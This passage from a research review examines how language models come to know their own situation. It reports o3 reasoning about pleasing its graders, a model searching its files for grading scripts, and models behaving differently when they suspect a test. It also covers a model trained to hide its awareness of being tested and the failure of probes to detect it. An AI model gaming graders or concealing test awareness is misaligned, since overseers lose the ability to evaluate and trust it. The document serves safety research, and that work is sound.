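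The information would be a self-model only if it included a fact about the system producing the answer, such as that this grader scores this system, that the score will change its weights, or that its answers tend to fail in a particular way. In one transcript, the late version of o3 reasoned that, as ChatGPT, it should write code that would please OpenAI's graders. Brad Pitt has to take the same step in Berglund and colleagues' example. But Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript by hand, so it does not show how often the model reasons this way.

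A small change to their documents could test whether o3 uses information about its identity. One set would state that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks and Google's rewards single ones, and the other would state the reverse. A model that follows graders in general would favor neither company's grader. If o3 followed OpenAI's grader, then switched to Google's after further fine-tuning made it identify as a Google model, it would be using information about its identity.

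Another version could test whether the model understands that its scores can change it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification, but their measure doesn't separate the two. Only the second needs to know that a bad score can lead to changes in its weights. Researchers could teach some copies of the model that the grader's scores update it, and teach others that training has ended and nobody will use the scores. If the two groups behaved differently, the copies would have some representation of their place in the training process.

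### Why reward would spread this reasoning

RL can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how quickly a behaviour should then spread. It concerns GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the responses and these score an average of Ā standard deviations above their group's mean, then each batch of training adds

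Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose responses with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than responses without it. The behaviour itself raises the group's mean by πg, so Ā = (1 − π)g. By the same rule, the alternatives lose as much as the behaviour gains. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = log(π/(1 − π)), therefore change by

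ΔL = 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Biologists use equations of this type to describe how a gene spreads through a population. A behaviour that never appears cannot spread, and a rare one spreads slowly at first. With the same advantage g, a behaviour's log-odds rise about eight times as fast when it appears in 20% of responses as when it appears in 2%. Beam's developers found that a behaviour's starting rate and advantage together predicted its later course better than the starting rate alone.

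This equation doesn't directly apply to the rise from 2% to 20.6% in o3, because OpenAI did not train o3 on the alignment tests. The model must have learned the habit elsewhere and carried it over to the tests. A theory of metagaming therefore has to explain how a behaviour learned in one environment spreads to others.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports that the framework was supported by experiments on several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

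To see why, suppose a developer has a fixed budget of a million training responses. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there gets a million chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one gets 1,000 chances, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets a million. Wijmans and colleagues' navigation agents that memorised a single house are a loose parallel.

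*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which each response uses either reasoning about reward or task-specific skills. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. Each halving of the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

These predictions depend on the assumptions that reasoning about reward earns more reward than the available alternatives, and that what a model learns about reward in one environment helps in another. They also apply to any general strategy, such as reading instructions carefully or checking arithmetic, so varied training could strengthen these habits without making a model think about its grader. A large enough network could also, in principle, learn a good response to every training environment without representing reward at all.

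The first public attempt to repeat the o3 result on an open model did not reproduce it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) applied Højmark and colleagues' method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers, and found no corresponding increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, which would be consistent with the theory. Alternatively, the fine-tuned copies may not have recalled the documents when they were relevant. Højmark and colleagues had trouble with recall in some environments.

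If this result and Bharadwaj and Kirk's both hold up, RL made Olmo mention tests more often without making it more willing to do what it believed a grader wanted.

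## Forecasting situational awareness

OpenAI's o3 came to side with its grader during RL, but Olmo 3 apparently did not. Developers would like to know before training starts which outcome to expect. People made such forecasts before any model showed much situational awareness, and enough has happened since to check them.

### Forecasts from usefulness

The best-known early forecasts argued that models would develop situational awareness because it is useful. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagined a company training a model called Alex with human feedback on many tasks, until it could do scientific research by itself. She described a spectrum of situational awareness from video-game characters through mice and dogs to schoolchildren. GPT-3 had little situational awareness. It could identify itself as a language model from OpenAI,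 but it could not consistently predict text about its own architecture and training.

Cotra expected Alex to go far beyond this because its training would contain so much evidence about its situation. Human ratings would reveal what raters like and what they overlook. The developers would tell Alex that it was a machine learning model, and work on machine learning would teach it how such models are made. Eventually, its own nature would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall.

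In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) forecast that models would develop situational awareness because it helps them earn reward. A model that represents the extent of its own knowledge can state its confidence more accurately, and one that represents its own abilities can choose plans it can carry out. In a later revision, they reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. The same questions had given inconclusive results with earlier models.

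Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separated general information about the world from self-locating information, such as which model is being trained and by which company. He thought models would easily learn general information from text. He was less sure they would learn self-locating information, because predicting the next word may not encourage a self-concept, and a model could memorise "I'm GPT-4" merely as the right reply to a question. He still expected situational awareness by default in systems such as personal assistants that answer email and use the web, but he suggested that coding might not require it.

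These forecasts contain no dates or scores, so we can only check their direction. They were right that models would learn a lot about how AI systems work. The o3 run also supports the expectation that RL would lead models to reason about what their graders want. It reveals a gap in Carlsmith's remark about coding, too. Writing a program may not require situational awareness, but during training something has to score the program. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the model regularly searched its files for the grading script, which he had not expected that year.

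The forecasts look weaker on self-locating information. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, built a test around the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model treated o4 and o5 as nonexistent and GPT-5 as the only possible next model, so the testers rewrote the scenario. Models also often get the date wrong. The text view predicts such mistakes.

Usefulness also wrongly predicts which abilities models will be better at. Knowing one's own limits would help with almost any graded task, whereas recognising an exam question would help with few. Yet in Li and colleagues' *AwarenessBench*, the median model beat people at recognising tests, while even the weakest group of people beat it by 18.1% on metacognition. Newer models may have reversed this pattern. Even so, a forecast should consider how easily a model can learn an ability from its training data as well as how much it would gain from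 that ability.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues turned the idea into a test, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which covers seven components of situational awareness. In one question, which *AwarenessBench* reuses, the model must choose which plan for persuading someone it could more easily carry out: replying thoughtfully to their messages, or relying on "my charm, wit, and beauty". To answer correctly, the model has to apply the fact that it is software, which the question does not mention.

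In another task, the model must choose which of two passages it is more likely to have written. In a third, called "stages", it must identify where in a model's life a text would occur, for instance in a test or in ordinary use. One of these texts is just a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a project-planning technique.

When the dataset came out, every model that Laine and colleagues tested scored above chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell well short of a human baseline on some tasks. More recent scores cover only parts of the dataset. On questions like the one about charm, the 18 models in *AwarenessBench* scored on average 62% above the chance rate, one of the smaller margins over chance in the benchmark. These scores cannot be compared with the original ones, because Li and colleagues removed very easy items from the datasets they adapted.

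A high score would also reveal less than the dataset's name suggests. Once a model knows it is an AI assistant, it can reject the plan that requires beauty using only general knowledge about AI assistants. The dataset therefore mostly tests whether a model applies what it has read about AI to itself, as Brad Pitt has to apply the newspaper report to himself in Berglund and colleagues' example. It does not test whether the model knows anything an outsider could not work out.

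### Whether evaluation awareness grows with size

Researchers now often use the "stages" task to measure evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used 400 texts from the task to study 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer of a model, they found the direction that separated its average activity on prompts about testing from its average activity on prompts about ordinary use, then measured how far each text moved the activity along that direction.

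They scored the direction by its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a model with N parameters, they reported a power law, which has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ cNᵏ

where c and k are constants fitted to the data. Chaudhary and colleagues say that this makes it possible to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

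A power law cannot hold indefinitely here, because the left-hand side never exceeds 0.5. As an invented example, suppose the left-hand side is 0.05 at 1 billion parameters and 0.25 at 70 billion. Then k is about 0.38, and the curve reaches a perfect score at about 440 billion parameters and predicts impossible scores for larger models.

The data are also less orderly than the formula suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, partly because they suspected the models had seen benchmark questions in training. The largest Gemma 3 model did not fit the trend either. Another model's score depended heavily on the chat template, even with the same weights.

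*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used a similar method on more sizes within each family and found no power law. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two checks gave no sign that the models had memorised the texts.

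Manek also asked the models whether each text came from a test. Their accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 77.0%, where guessing would give 50%, and the smallest Gemma scored highest. The probe had its highest AUROC, 0.873, on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but that model did no better than chance when asked. So the probe's AUROC does not reliably predict even whether a model can answer the question.

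A later study suggests that models of different sizes rely on different clues to tell tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts as one or the other and explain their choices, then had another model sort the explanations. For models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details, such as multiple-choice options or a made-up website. At around 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

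A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each word contributed. In the smaller Phi-3 model, the top 5% of words and symbols made up about 70% of the total contribution, compared with about 45% in the larger one. The larger model apparently used more of the prompt.

On the earlier curve, then, a small model may score high because it has noticed the layout of an exam, while a large model may also remember particular benchmarks and make inferences about the person asking. If so, the curve doesn't track the growth of one ability, and we can't extend it to predict how well a frontier model would recognise a test that looks like ordinary work. Singh and Chaudhary's evidence covers only models below 14 billion parameters, and even the largest of these relied mostly on format, so "from format to context" overstates the shift.

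### What testers find in recent models

For closed models, outsiders usually have to measure situational awareness by asking the model or reading its reasoning. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations or coding sessions. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each closed family, the newest model scored highest. Among three OpenAI models, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

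Differences of this size are easy to create by accident. Li and colleagues chose the most effective questions for each model separately, because using the same questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had written the conversation. Every model judged Claude Opus 4.5's real coding sessions to be the most like ordinary use. Across all writers, though, the models' answers classed real sessions as tests about half of the time, even though the models distinguished real sessions from tests fairly well.

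Being able to recognise a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. The table combines figures from outside testers and from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Li and colleagues cite the first two rows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the next two, which come from Anthropic. The last row comes from *SayDo* (2026), which tests whether models give dangerous instructions to robots.

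| Model | Tester | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research | Mentions of testing in its reasoning | Up to a third of runs in tests for scheming |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Mentions of testing, at different points in training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Asking afterwards; counting unprompted mentions | 12.5%; 11.0% |
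| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Asking afterwards; counting unprompted mentions | 45.5%; 2.3% |
| Several models, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | *SayDo* | Suspicion of a test in visible reasoning, on hazardous tasks | 19% with a single reply; 6% when controlling the robot step by step |

The rates depend on the tests as well as the models. Hobbhahn recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, far below its highest figure in the table.

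The two Opus models show why unprompted mentions are a poor basis for forecasting evaluation awareness. These mentions fell by almost four-fifths between versions, but recognition more than tripled when the institute asked afterwards. This does not prove that Opus 4.6 noticed the tests while it was working, since the question may have prompted it to reconsider. A model that had become more likely to call anything a test would also score higher, so interpreting the detection rate requires a false-alarm rate too. Even so, a developer can't treat the fall in mentions as a fall in awareness.

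*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model's outputs very often mentioned that it was being tested. That decision was reasonable, but a rule based on it would let through a model that recognised the same tests without mentioning it.

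Recognizing a test also does not determine what a model will do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the robot episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the other episodes. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it. *SayDo* found no sign of suspicion in the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, but the researchers saw only summaries of that reasoning.

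Hobbhahn thinks evaluation awareness rises by default in models trained with RL, whichever company trains them. By the end of training, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had used a different procedure. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo removed examples that mentioned tests and then trained a model against scheming, but such mentions still increased. These results are good evidence that the increase doesn't come from one company's mistake, but weaker evidence of a general law, because later training nearly eliminated such reasoning on one of o3's tests.

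Researchers could avoid relying on what a model writes by reading its internal activity, but current methods are not good enough. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it not to discuss tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, unless the prompt said that the conversation was a test.

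Linear probes and two other kinds of methods could not reliably predict the symbol from earlier activity. Donnelly and colleagues had built these tools on the original Qwen, and the extra training may have changed what the tools needed to detect. A developer who used a probe from one stage of training at a later stage would face the same difficulty.

### Whether better reasoning is enough

If models recognise tests by inference, better reasoning should make them more aware of their situation. Sahoo and colleagues call this "the reasoning trap". The same rules of inference apply to every subject, so a model that gets better at reasoning about medical diagnoses can also reason better about itself. It might infer that it is probably in a safety test because the requests are becoming more sensitive, as they do in such tests. If it has also learned that developers retrain models that fail, it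 can infer that a bad answer would lead to retraining.

The argument identifies a real route to situational awareness, but its formal version proves little. The main theorem says that better reasoning about the outside world will not reduce situational awareness, and will increase it if the improvement is large enough. It gives no way to calculate how large. Sahoo and colleagues also propose that awareness grows in proportion to

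(1 + D)(1 + I)(1 + A) − 1

where D, I and A are improvements in deduction, induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They conclude that balanced improvements are disproportionately dangerous. Yet improving all three by 10% gives 0.331, while improving one of them by 30% gives 0.300. Even if the formula were right, and they offer no data for it, balance would add only about a tenth.

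Reasoning also needs true premises. If a model has picked up another company's name, better reasoning will still start from that mistake. In *AwarenessBench*, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model had almost the same user rating for general quality, but DeepSeek-R1's overall awareness score was about 24% higher. That score also covers social skills and planning, so the gap is only a weak objection to Sahoo and colleagues.

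The o3 run is more informative because RL for capabilities made the model mention tests far more often without making it significantly better at recognising them. Better reasoning probably helps a model use the clues it has, but a forecast based on reasoning ability alone would leave out what the model has read about itself and whether its training rewards it for thinking about its situation.

### Removing AI research from the training data

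If models learn about their situation largely from text, developers could try leaving that text out. One proposal is to remove machine learning papers and online discussions of AI safety from pretraining. To deceive its developers, a model would need to know that it was in training, what they look for and how they examine its internal activity. Without those documents, it would know less about all three.

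How much this weakens the model depends on how much training data the developers remove. A model that has never read machine learning papers will be worse at machine learning, and losing so much careful technical writing might also weaken its general reasoning. The model also could not help much with safety research, though developers could reduce this problem by testing the model first and then training a separate copy on the missing material.

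Capable models are harder to keep ignorant of their situation. Cotra argues that removing every useful clue would greatly reduce a model's economic value. Sahoo and colleagues describe how a model could infer that it is a language model by noticing that its knowledge stops at a certain date, that it writes one token at a time and that it remembers nothing between conversations. An agent with a web browser can look up how developers test such models. RL adds information that no document contains, because the model can learn from its rewards which outputs its particular grader scores highly.

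Filtering should therefore work better on specific facts than on the general idea of being an AI. A model can easily guess that tests exist, but is much less likely to guess the exact wording of a benchmark. In Singh and Chaudhary's study, some of the larger models' explanations cited benchmarks the models remembered, and filtering could remove that clue. Developers would have to filter the post-training data too, since Olmo 3 learned from example answers in which another model considered whether it was being tested.

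The filtering experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* measured how models chose to act, not what they knew about their situation. Researchers could test the effect on knowledge by removing all descriptions of one benchmark from the training data and keeping descriptions of an equally difficult one. If filtering works, the model should recognise the second benchmark more often than the first, even after RL.

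### Forecasting from the training plan

The conditions of a model's training allow more specific forecasts of what it will learn about itself than its size, general reasoning ability or usefulness, which are too broad to predict this. The table lists what each condition should produce and how a developer could check for it in intermediate versions of the model.

| Training condition | Self-knowledge it should increase | How to measure it during training | Strength of the evidence |
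|---|---|---|---|
| Much text about AI in the corpus | What AI systems are like and how people test them | Train matched models with and without the text, then ask about facts found only there | Strong for general facts and for behaviour; weak for facts about the particular model |
| Training on one role | Which name, style and messages belong to the assistant | Show the same text as the assistant's message and as a user's, then compare confidence and claims of authorship | Moderate; the stage at which it appears comes mainly from Olmo 3 |
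| Contrastive preferences | Whether something has disturbed its internal activity | Inject concepts and subtract false alarms from detections | Moderate that contrast is the cause, but the effect is small and fragile |
| Varied graded tasks | What graders reward, and possibly its own place in training | Give copies opposite beliefs about the grader and compare what they do | Moderate for o3, with no matching result in Olmo 3; weak for the role of variety |
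| Lasting memory or a body | Its own past actions and its present limits or damage | Replace its records with another agent's, or alter the body, and see whether it adjusts | Strong that built-in self-models help robots; weak that they arise unaided; almost none for language models |

Most of these measurements compare what a model does under two conditions instead of counting what it says about itself. The two methods can give opposite results. In Olmo 3, preference training improved the detection of injected concepts but reduced mentions of being tested. A developer who tracked only the mentions would have concluded that the model lost self-knowledge, even though this training stage added some.

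The forecast for varied tasks is the easiest to get wrong, because a model can represent a grader without representing itself as the one being graded. To predict whether it will learn that it is the one being graded, a developer would have to know whether any of the tasks reward learning this. For instance, a task might give the model some records of its own work and some of another model's, and score it on how well it accounts for its own mistakes.

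Lasting memory could create that situation without anyone designing it. An assistant that works on a project for months will read its own notes as well as notes from its users and other models. If training continues throughout, telling these apart should improve its score whenever the writers make different kinds of mistakes. The robot episodes in *SayDo* do not test this forecast, because the models finished training before they controlled a robot.
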